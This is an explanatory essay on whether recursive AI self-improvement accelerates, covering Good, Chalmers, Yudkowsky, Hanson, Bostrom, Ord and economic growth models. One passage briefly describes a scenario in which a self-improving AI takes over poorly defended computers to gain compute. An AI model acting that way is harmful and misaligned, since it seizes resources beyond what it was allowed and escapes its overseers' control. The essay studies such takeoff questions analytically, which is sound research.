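# Recursive self-improvement: do improvements make later improvements larger?

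## What it means for one improvement to enlarge the next

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help to make better ones. Some of this already happens. Several leading AI companies report that AI writes most of their new code, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). It is still unclear whether the process speeds itself up. A better system leads to runaway improvement only if it also improves the work that produces its successor, and by enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of further progress.

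It is easy to run three claims together here, each stronger than the one before:

- (a) An improved system is a better improver than its predecessor at equal cost.
- (b) It is better by enough that successive gains stop shrinking.
- (c) This lasts over many generations, with compute (processing power) and staff held fixed.

Researchers have reported (a) in narrow experiments. There is no known published demonstration of (b) or (c), and some recent evidence points against (b) for today's systems. In *CoEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models develop an AI system over repeated rounds, the first gain was the largest in 25 of the 28 improving runs analyzed. In the longer runs, the share of new versions that set a record fell by more than half from the first half of the run to the second. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a rough calculation for the AI industry as a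 whole in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. It suggests that the feedback from AI into AI research is growing but is still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. They do not rule out that it will soon become strong enough.

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the original argument in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reprints the passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), but replaces Good's certainty with a quantity to estimate, which is how much thinking ability a system gains when it uses the ability it already has to improve itself.

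In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Yudkowsky described the system at the start of such a chain, which he called a seed AI, as an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. The term now means a hypothetical first system that could start improving itself without further human work. He expected an early seed AI to be limited, working on small parts of itself and using simple performance measures that its programmers supplied. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets his core idea as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, whereas ordinary optimisation only raises its performance at tasks.

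### Better at the task, or better at improving

A kernel is a small program that carries out one mathematical operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a chip. Suppose an AI agent writes a kernel that cuts the cost of training a model by a tenth. Every later training run is cheaper, but the same agent has to look for the next kernel with the same tools, and the easiest saving is gone. The faster kernel is a first-order gain, a change that makes a system better at its tasks.

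Now suppose the agent changes how it searches by writing a tool that shows which operations waste the most time and keeping a log of failed ideas. Both are part of the harness, the code around a model that controls its search, memory, tools and checks. These changes don't immediately make any training run cheaper, but the next search finds more savings for the same money. This is a second-order effect, a change that makes a system better at producing further improvements.

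The distinction between improvements that enlarge later ones and improvements that don't is not perfectly sharp, since a faster kernel also reduces the compute that experiments need and so helps a little with whatever comes next. This help is limited, however, because a kernel that already runs at 50 per cent of the possible efficiency can improve only by a factor of two, as Cunningham and colleagues observe.

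Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) draws a similar distinction with money. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a bond that pays $500 a year, spends the $500, and believes he has harnessed compound interest. His income rises once, to $100,500, and then stops growing. If he instead held $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent and reinvested 80 per cent of the interest, the holding would grow by 4 per cent every year. Yudkowsky's software equivalent of the single bond is a compiler (a program that translates human-written code into machine instructions) that optimises its own code. The compiler becomes faster but contains only the optimisations it had before, so running it on itself again produces no further improvement.

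A system can even rewrite itself without making its later improvements larger. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) describes work by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues in which a language model edited some of its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Each session began from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one, and the result doesn't show whether the edited model is better at making further edits.

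A high score at the task is also not a reliable sign of skill at improving. Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piękos, Jürgen Schmidhuber and their colleagues built the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own harness. According to The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber’s vision*, they argue that a high-scoring agent may have weaker descendants than a lower-scoring one. Their system therefore rates an agent by how its descendants perform.

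So claim (a) needs its own measurement, and several papers from 2026 specify one. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires that a successor, built with its predecessor's help, achieve either a comparable further improvement with less work or a greater one with the same resources. The word "further" matters because the two systems may start from different scores. Suppose one system starts at a score of 50 and takes ten hours to reach 60, and a later one starts at 58 and takes three hours to reach 60. The later system gets there sooner only because it started eight points higher. It improved by about 0.7 points per hour, compared with 1 point per hour for the earlier system.

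*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds a control in which the improver stays fixed while the rest of the system improves. Only a gain over that control, at a matched budget, shows that revising the improver contributed anything.

Many systems would look recursive without passing such a test. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes structural recursion, where a change made in one round controls a later round, from effective recursion, where the change also yields better successors under comparable budgets and independent assessment. Making the improver's code editable is enough for structural recursion, but effective recursion is harder to establish. The paper's example of this difficulty is AIDE², a research agent whose reported successive improvements carried over to tasks outside the process. Its improver does not yet have a decisive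 advantage over a strong baseline. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) applies a looser criterion, whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next one. It still classes systems as precursors if their rules for proposing and selecting changes stay largely fixed.

### When a gain counts as larger

Claim (b) is about the size of successive gains. For example, a system might start with a capability of 100 on some scale and go through three generations, each built with help from the one before.

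| Gains | Capability reached | Growth rate per generation | Course if the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 6.4 | 110, 118, 124.4 | 10%, 7.3%, 5.4% | Levels off at 150 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 110, 120, 130 | 10%, 9.1%, 8.3% | Straight line |
| 10, 11, 12.1 | 110, 121, 133.1 | 10%, 10%, 10% | Steady exponential growth |
| 10, 13.2, 18.5 | 110, 123.2, 141.7 | 10%, 12%, 15% | Acceleration |

In the top row each gain is four-fifths of the last. The gains add up to 10 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 50, so capability approaches 150 but never passes it. Claim (a) can still hold in every generation, because each system may be better at finding improvements than its predecessor while the remaining improvements get harder to find at an even faster rate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this rising difficulty "frontier hardening" and sets it against the recursive gain, the boost a more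 capable system gives to later research.

Gains of 10, 10 and 10 satisfy (b), which requires only that gains stop shrinking, but capability then rises in a straight line and its growth rate falls. With gains of 10, 11 and 12.1, each gain is larger than the last, and capability compounds at a constant rate, like money in a savings account. Gains of 10, 10.5 and 11 fall between these cases, because the gains increase while the growth rate drops from 10 to about 9 per cent. Only the bottom row shows acceleration, because it is the only one in which the growth rate rises.

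"Each improvement makes the next one larger" is therefore true of both the third and fourth rows, but showing the third does not establish the fourth. Whether the claim is true also depends on the scale used to measure improvements. Cunningham and colleagues use algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Suppose a training run takes 100 units of compute and three discoveries each halve the compute needed, to 50, then 25, then 12.5. Measured by compute saved, the gains shrink from 50 to 25 to 12.5. Efficiency rises from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, so its gains grow from 1 to 2 to 4 in absolute terms, though each discovery is the same size when measured in doublings.

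This is a practical problem because capability has no agreed unit. Cunningham and colleagues name two common stand-ins, both of which they consider flawed. One is the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model that the research institute Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. It isn't obvious that equal steps on either measure mean equal improvements. Benchmarks with a maximum score make later improvements look smaller, since gains have to shrink near the top. Different quantities can also follow different rows of the table at once. For example, algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while capability did not, if each further saving in compute added less capability than the last.

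The table is organized by generation and doesn't show how long each one takes. Generation time, the time needed for one pass through the improvement loop, can also change. In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky imagines chip designers who run as software on the chips they design. Their first doubling of chip speed takes 18 months. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months and the one after that four and a half. Each generation brings the same proportional gain, as in the third row, but on these assumptions an endless series of doublings would fit into 36 months.

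Yudkowsky grants that such an infinity is physically impossible, and he meant the scenario only to illustrate how feedback alters a growth curve. Some authors, including Cunningham and colleagues, nonetheless define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. More commonly, the phrase means a dramatic but finite speed-up of AI progress, driven by AI.

### Keeping the outside inputs fixed

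Claim (c) adds the condition that compute and staff stay the same, because AI companies keep buying chips and hiring people. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the total stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and staff at the leading companies grew by a factor of two to three a year over 2023–2025. With inputs rising at that pace, AI could improve faster and faster without any second-order effect.

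Compute comes in three kinds, according to its use:

- Training compute goes into the run that produces a model.
- Experimental compute pays for the trial runs in which researchers test ideas. One estimate for OpenAI in 2024 put it at 90 per cent of the company's research and development compute.
- Inference compute runs finished models, including those at work as researchers.

A shortage of any of the three could weaken the loop. For example, ten thousand automated researchers with too few chips would soon be waiting to test their ideas.

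Cunningham and colleagues prefer the term self-sustaining acceleration, which means that the growth rate of AI capability keeps rising while all these outside inputs stay fixed. Holding the inputs fixed excludes a feedback loop that certainly exists, in which better models bring in revenue that buys more chips. That loop, which they model separately, may speed up progress a good deal, but it does not show that AI systems are getting better at improving AI. A burst of acceleration does not amount to (c) either, because the feedback may weaken as one input after another runs short.

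### One term, several meanings

Authors use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things, so the phrase alone doesn't answer these questions. Two researchers at METR sorted the current uses in a research note. One group, which includes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, uses the term for any feedback from models into the making of models. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve it for full automation, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor by itself. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

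On the loosest definition, recursive self-improvement started years ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. If the test is full automation, then on public evidence it has not started, because Sarma and colleagues find no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successors.

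Lambert also answers no, but for a different reason. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he argues that a true self-improvement loop must be closed, amplify itself and keep running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, and progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

Even one person may use "recursive self-improvement" in two senses within a month. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a survey of the literature, quotes the strict definition that Clark published with Favaro in June 2026. It also quotes Clark's newsletter from the same month, which distinguishes that "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity compounds.

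An older complaint comes from Simon Lermen, who objects in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that Yudkowsky meant an AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on, and that companies now apply the term to automated research. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, distinguishes easy recursive self-improvement, in which AIs replace human researchers and build other, better AIs, from the hard kind, in which a system redesigns itself and keeps its memories and goals.

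In a 2008 reply to Yudkowsky's essay, the economist Robin Hanson described the difficulty of defining recursion. If it means accelerating growth, he wrote, then it is an open question whether any given scenario is recursive. If it means a loop of factors that encourage one another, growth may or may not accelerate, since some such loops don't produce acceleration. The METR researchers decided to stop using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term.

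In the loose meaning, AI systems help make better AI systems, which help in turn. This meaning does less harm than the strict ones, as long as no one draws conclusions about speed from it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that progress could slow down even if machines did all the research, either because ideas get harder to find or because some other input limits the loop. Good overlooked that possibility when he wrote "unquestionably".

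## The argument from self-improvement to a runaway

Good made his case in a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so he expected the first one to be "the last invention that man need ever make".

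This describes a single step, from one machine to a better one. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good left implicit the repetition, in which the first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. The full argument needs four premises.

1. Machines can match people at designing AI systems.
2. A better designer builds a better successor.
3. The gain in design ability does not shrink from one generation to the next.
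4. Nothing stops the process early.

If all four premises hold, design ability eventually passes any given level. Good started from a machine that already satisfied the first premise, and he argued for the second. He never stated the third. Without it, the machines could improve by smaller and smaller amounts and level off not far above the first machine. By writing "unquestionably", Good therefore assumed a second-order effect strong enough to keep the gains from shrinking, which is claim (b).

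The four premises together do not determine the speed of improvement, because equal gains at equal intervals produce only linear growth. A runaway in the ordinary sense also requires that the gains get larger or the generations get shorter.

### How much better the next designer has to be

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguishes AI, which has at least human-level intelligence; AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person; and AI++, which is at least as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each step is conditional on nothing preventing intelligent systems from using their abilities to create further ones.

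The last step depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis. As Yudkowsky quotes it, an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Suppose people have an intelligence of 100 on some scale and can design a machine with 110. That machine is 10 points above its designers, so it can design a machine with 120, which is 10 points better than they could design. The next one reaches 130. The gains stay the same size, the smallest that the third premise allows.

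The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered that his definitions already rule this out by stipulating a minimum gain at every step. The stipulation deals with the formal point, but it can't settle whether a successor that much better can always be built. Chalmers thought that doubting the proportionality thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators concentrated on it.

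Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter. He argued that IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and culture keeps developing, so ordinary progress would eventually produce superintelligence. Chalmers replied that 300 years at that rate would add 90 IQ points, which is enough for AI+ at best. So Chalmers's argument is interesting only if machines reach superintelligence much sooner than ordinary progress would.

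Yudkowsky expected AI to improve quickly because the feedback would be of a new kind. He made this argument in "Recursive Self-Improvement", a 2008 essay reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The essay sorts the causes of any solved problem into levels. The lowest level is the problem itself, such as building a bridge. The next levels are knowledge, methods for gaining knowledge such as science, and the mind's own algorithms. The top level is the process that built the mind. For people, that process is natural selection, which building bridges does not change.

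Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, but the AI uses such an algorithm itself and can install the new one, so solving a problem at the bottom level also does the work of the top level. Yudkowsky expected a system that closed this loop either to stall or to take off. Eurisko, a program that could modify its own rules of thumb, stalled: it improved some of its rules, which led to a few further improvements, and then the improvements stopped. Anything in between, he argued, would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns for the system to pass through an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

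In his 2013 paper on the returns to reinvested thinking ability, Yudkowsky uses as an illustration the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the pile led to an average of k new neutrons. When k reached 1.0006, the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without those late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. The pile's growth rate therefore depended on both the return, k, and the delay before the next round, which corresponds to generation time. Yudkowsky adds that uranium atoms aren't intelligent and that he isn't arguing by analogy.

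He then describes three possible worlds.

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Returns grow only with the logarithm of the work invested. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work return about 6.908 units. Adding that return to the original investment and repeating the process forever raises it only to about 6.915.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI systems take over a growing share of the world's thinking, and economic growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy would come to double in between a month and a year.
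- **Explosion (k well above 1, with little delay).** A system rewrites its own software, or gets hold of vastly more computers, and can reinvest the result without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

The third premise is false in the first world and true in the other two. Good considered only the last.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that a system's intelligence rises at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Past a point he calls the crossover, the system supplies most of the effort itself. If its effort then doubles while recalcitrance also doubles, it improves at the same pace as before. If recalcitrance triples instead, improvement slows, even though the system has become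 a better designer.

Some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance concern resources that already exist, such as spare computing hardware and the text of the internet. Yudkowsky's 2008 posts describe a similar scenario, in which a slowly improving AI takes over poorly defended computers. He supposes that 10,000 times as much computing power might make it improve ten times as fast. Every later improvement to its code would also run on the added machines, so the extra hardware could push the system past the threshold. But a system can claim such resources only once. They could explain a fast start, and a test of self-sustaining acceleration has to hold them fixed because they are outside inputs.

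### Whether machines can take over the designing

Philosophers have mostly attacked the first premise. Chalmers defends it by appealing to brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to copy its workings in detail, and that the copy would be an AI. J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued, for different reasons, that no computer can do everything a human mind does. Chalmers replies that the AI doesn't have to be a conventional computer, and could be any artificial system that uses the same processes as the brain. John Searle and Ned Block argued that a machine might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers replies that a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

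Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher, objected on more practical grounds that people would need complete knowledge of their own psychology before they could design anything smarter than themselves. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution can produce abilities by a route quite unlike the human one. The systems of the 2020s support his reply, since their makers trained them on data and still understand little of how they work. Whether the premise is true now looks like an empirical question. It also requires less than the old debate assumed, because a system could match people at AI research and remain worse than them at many other things.

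Good's version of the second premise, that a better designer builds a better successor, has a difficulty. He compared his machine with "any man", but large teams design AI systems, using tools and published results from thousands of other people. A machine could outclass each of these people individually and still add little to what they produce together. Yudkowsky ascribes to Hanson the view that no single AI would contribute more than a tiny fraction of total progress in computer science.

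Yudkowsky doubts that many weaker minds can match a better one. In his debate with Hanson, he observes that a human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees together don't equal one person. He also argues that a thousand scientists who read one another's papers are not the same as a single mind that holds all the papers at once. These comparisons support the idea that a sufficiently better designer would outperform many weaker ones, but they don't show how much better an early self-improving system would be.

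The AI researcher François Chollet disputed the idea that a designer can be good at its work regardless of its surroundings. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) he argued that intelligence is situational, because a brain works as one part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. In his view, a much better brain in the same surroundings won't necessarily achieve much more. Chalmers had already answered related worries from Francis Heylighen, about embodiment, and Chris Nunn, about culture. He replied that AI can have a body and a culture too, for example in a robotic body among other intelligent systems.

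This reply shows that a machine can be situated, but it doesn't answer every version of Chollet's point. For example, if automated researchers have too few chips for their experiments, extra intelligence helps them less and less. The second premise remains true because each designer is still somewhat better than the last, but the gains shrink. Many objections to the second premise are actually objections to the third.

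### What human evolution can tell us about the gains

David Thorstad, also a philosopher, mainly targets that premise in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion assume sustained growth over many generations of machines without adequately defending the assumption. He also sees reasons to expect the opposite: good ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and hardware runs into physical limits. If he is right about the burden of proof, advocates must do more than show that such growth is possible. They need evidence that improvements won't become too hard to keep making, and they have usually looked for it in the history of the brain and of technology.

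Yudkowsky argues from evolution that the search for better brain designs met no diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. Natural selection is an inefficient search that tries small variations on whatever already exists, with roughly constant effort. If better brains had become steeply harder to find, each advance would have taken far longer than the one before. But according to Yudkowsky, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and human intelligence did not require a brain a hundred times the size of a chimpanzee's.

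He acknowledges that natural selection is not recursive, because the brains it produced did not design later brains. The evidence therefore covers only one part of the third premise, how quickly improvement gets harder for a designer that stays the same. He infers that if an unchanging designer made steady gains, one that kept getting better should make larger and larger gains.

One weakness of this argument is that the effort may not have been constant. Yudkowsky allows that sexual selection, or the growing importance of brains for survival, could have sped up brain evolution in the last few million years. Another is that we have no unit for comparing the two steps, so nobody knows whether *Homo erectus* gained as much intelligence over *Australopithecus* as *Homo sapiens* gained over *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky calls the comparison "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote to his 2013 paper.

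Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised the possibility that intelligence almost never evolves, in which case the few species able to study their own past would all descend from extraordinarily lucky lineages. They were responding to a different argument, that evolution is evidence people could evolve an AI artificially, and Chalmers gave that argument a secondary role because of their objection. The objection also applies here, because a smooth evolutionary record doesn't prove that the path was easy if only species that had a smooth path exist to study it.

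Finally, the record stops at human beings. It gives some reason to doubt that improvement gets steeply harder below our level, but the third premise is about machines above that level. Those machines would also search by understanding the problem, and Yudkowsky notes as a possible loophole that such a search might meet diminishing returns where a blind search did not.

### Tools that improve tools

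Hanson preferred to look at technology, where people have long used inventions to make further inventions. In the 2008 debate he imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use the improved tools to improve them again, and continue in secret until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that bursts in which tools improve one another do happen but usually end quickly, and that no more than three in history were large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

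The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier and in more detail than almost anyone, yet the tools did not make his team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson argued that besides a few big insights, a tool needs thousands of small ones, which come from a large community of makers and users. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his conclusion from such cases, that many people improve many technologies over decades and each invention becomes a starting point for others, as gears did for the steam engine and the steam engine did for the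 railway.

Engelbart is a single example, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, so it's hard to know what a longer trial would have shown. Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed more fundamentally, because Engelbart's tools didn't change his team's brains. "Inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry," he wrote, and every technological advance in history has come from minds with the same basic design. An AI could use its gains to improve the system it thinks with.

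Yudkowsky also drew support from the chip industry, where engineers need computers to design the next generation of computers. Intel spent exponentially more on research and factories over the decades, but by his account the power of its chips grew faster than the spending did. If each doubling of effort quadrupled the speed of the chips, and the engineers were programs running on those chips, then doubling their effort would make them four times as fast. Anyone who proposes a rise in difficulty steep enough to stop such engineers, he argues, has to explain why it didn't stop the human ones.

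This is a good challenge, but it applies only in fields where output has grown faster than effort. In chip-making, much of the spending went on plants and machinery, which faster thinking would not replace. The trend in the speed of individual processors also broke down in 2004.

Science as a whole looks like a much weaker case for a runaway. The number of papers published worldwide doubles about every 27 years, but Yudkowsky strongly doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He cites an estimate that US productivity growth, after allowing for labour and capital, fell from 0.75 per cent a year before the 1970s to 0.25 per cent afterwards. Chollet made this pattern central to his case. He argues that science is already a self-improving system, because it builds its own instruments and methods, yet it has made roughly linear progress while the effort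 going into it grew exponentially.

The implications for AI depend partly on the cause. One explanation is that discoveries get harder about as fast as the number of scientists grows, which would hinder machines as much as people. Yudkowsky suspects instead that the average researcher contributes less as a field gets more crowded. Machines might avoid some of that loss, although copies of one system could duplicate one another's work.

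Whether self-improvement runs away also depends on how much each step of progress contributes to the next. If AI researchers, themselves AI systems, found a way every year to halve the computation needed to run one of them, the same chips would hold twice as many researchers after one year and four times as many after two. Effort would grow exponentially while progress, counted in halvings, stayed at one a year. This would match Chollet's description of science as linear progress from exponentially rising effort, yet the loop would sustain itself, because each halving would supply the additional researchers. Physics has no such loop, since discovering a new particle doesn't double the number of physicists. AI research might have one, at least for a while, and we can't tell from the history of other sciences whether it will.

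So neither evolutionary nor technological history establishes the third premise. Evolution suggests that improvement need not get hard quickly. In technology, the returns from some loops held up for decades, but many other loops faded.

### What could stop it early

Chalmers uses the word "defeaters" for things that keep intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further systems. Examples include a nuclear war and a decision by people or machines to stop. He claims only that nothing within AI itself can rule defeaters out, not that they are unlikely.

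Limits inside the process are a different matter. Yudkowsky argues that physics leaves a great deal of room. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and pass signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so it should be physically possible to run a mind at least a million times faster than a human one. At that speed, a year of thought would take 31 seconds. However, the final limits of physics are only the last in a series of ceilings. Ord lists several that may lie far below them:

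- the best possible silicon chip may fall well short of the best possible computer;
- the best possible neural network may make poor use of the computation it gets;
- some skills may depend on training data that nobody has or can collect in time;
- the first system may have weaknesses that it can't improve its way out of.

He gives the example of an agent that repeatedly rewrites its own harness while the underlying model stays fixed. It may make some progress, but he thinks it very unlikely to take off. An explosion is still possible with a ceiling, since growth that stops at a thousand times its starting level would still transform the world. But a ceiling makes the fourth premise a matter of degree, and means that two intelligence explosions could end at quite different levels.

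Ord also describes how self-improvement could neither stall nor run away, an outcome Yudkowsky thought would take a near-miracle because it required a finely balanced law of diminishing returns. As AI systems take over from people, each pass round the loop gets shorter and growth speeds up, until some step can't be shortened any further. If each pass still adds the same percentage, growth then settles at a faster but steady exponential rate and later levels off. In this account, the minimum time per pass largely replaces the fine balance. Some balance is still needed, however, because the same percentage gain on every pass is itself a strong form of the third premise.

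### Which of these disputes evidence can settle

Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on what to compare a self-improving AI with, and no experiment settles the question. Hanson argued that any new thing can be described either as unprecedented or as another case of something familiar, and that past growth has often created new ways to grow. Yudkowsky thought we can't predict what the new feedback loop will do from a description too coarse to include it.

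Yudkowsky reports asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a chart of computing power kept to its historical pace even after computers had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered that such intelligence was what would keep the trend going. They disagreed because Kurzweil assumed the trend would hold even with smarter machines, while Yudkowsky thought the trend depended on the engineers, so much faster engineers ought to break it. Yudkowsky proposed building a causal model that fits all the historical precedents, from hominid brains to chip factories, rather than choosing a favourite. Part of the disagreement would then become a question of estimating numbers.

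The choice of scale is also conceptual, and it can decide whether gains count as shrinking. Chess programs seem to improve linearly in Elo points, the standard chess rating. Ord points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale. The same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Shortages can also be described in two ways. If a machine could design a better successor but lacks the chips to train it, we can say either that an outside obstacle stopped the process or that the machine was never able to build the successor. Chalmers concedes that resource limits can be counted either way. Holding compute fixed from the start, as the definition of self-sustaining acceleration does, at least makes clear which case is being tested.

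With those choices made, the remaining questions are empirical: whether AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, how much better each system is than its predecessor at the same cost, and how quickly the work gets harder. Ord proves that returns observed over a finite period can't establish whether growth would go on to infinity, because that depends on what happens beyond the range of the data. The data can still show whether the gains shrank within that range.

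## How strong the feedback has to be

Whether gains shrink from one generation to the next depends on two opposing effects. A better system supplies more research, but each improvement leaves harder ones behind it. Economists already had a formula for weighing the two. Charles I. Jones published it in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of a whole economy, and several recent models of recursive self-improvement start from it. In the version that Ord uses, with A standing for algorithmic efficiency, it reads:

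progress per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is. Whether a feedback loop can run away depends on the two exponents, λ (lambda) and β (beta).

### Duplication and harder ideas

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ equals 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. In practice, some researchers repeat one another's work or lose time coordinating, which puts λ below 1. At 0.7, doubling the staff multiplies progress by 2^0.7, or about 1.6, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by only about five.

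The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate is progress divided by A, or δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If the staff stays the same size and β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate, so if the first doubling takes one year, the next three take two, four and eight years. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. For any β above zero, growth slows unless research effort increases.

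Jones argued that economic growth stayed steady because research effort increased. Better technology supported a larger population, which included more people to look for ideas. Cunningham and colleagues report that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has also required more and more research.

If research labour grows at a constant rate, efficiency growth settles at the rate where the extra labour just makes up for ideas getting harder to find. That rate is r times the growth rate of labour, where r = λ/β is the return to research. The research organisation Forethought defines r by the same relation in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, where outputs grow at g × r per cent if inputs grow exponentially at g per cent. So a field with an r of 0.5 that doubles its effort every year doubles its efficiency every two years. When effort grows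 steadily, the total effort to date grows at the same rate, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when total effort doubles.

### When machines supply the labour

Now suppose AI systems do all the research, each of them as well as a person would. The amount of labour depends on how many of them the available chips can run, which is compute (C) multiplied by efficiency:

L = C × A

If the chips can run 1,000 automated researchers today, they can run 2,000 once efficiency has doubled. (This assumes that the cost of running a model falls in step with the cost of training it.) Substituting C × A for L in Jones's law and dividing by A gives:

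growth rate of efficiency = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are twice as many researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. If r = λ/β is greater than 1, the growth rate rises with every doubling even when the number of chips is fixed, so the acceleration is self-sustaining. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows down.

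More compute speeds up growth but doesn't change this condition. With λ at 0.7, ten times as many chips make efficiency grow about five times as fast at every stage, but growth that was slowing down still slows down.

Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β of A in the formula for progress. Both quantities equal 1 when λ equals β and exceed 1 when λ is larger, but their values usually differ otherwise. For example, when λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2, the return to research is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.2.

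Ord also points out that this models an efficiency explosion, or labour explosion, in which the researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since automated researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. But the model also makes an explosion easier to reach by treating labour as the only input that has to grow, although researchers also need chips for their experiments.

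### Two sets of numbers

Swapping two plausible-looking values for λ and β is enough to change whether efficiency doublings slow down or speed up. Suppose compute stays fixed after full automation and the first doubling takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.7 and β is 1, this factor is 1.23, so the second doubling takes about 15 months and later ones take even longer. If λ is 1 and β is 0.7, the factor is 0.81, and the doubling time shrinks to about 10 months for the second and keeps falling.

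| Doubling | Efficiency reached | λ = 0.7, β = 1 (r = 0.7) | λ = 1, β = 0.7 (r = 1.43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 4 | 14.8 months | 9.7 months |
| 3rd | 8 | 18.2 months | 7.9 months |
| 5th | 32 | 27.6 months | 5.2 months |
| 10th | 1,024 | 78 months | 1.8 months |
| First ten together | 1,024 | 30 years | 4.7 years |

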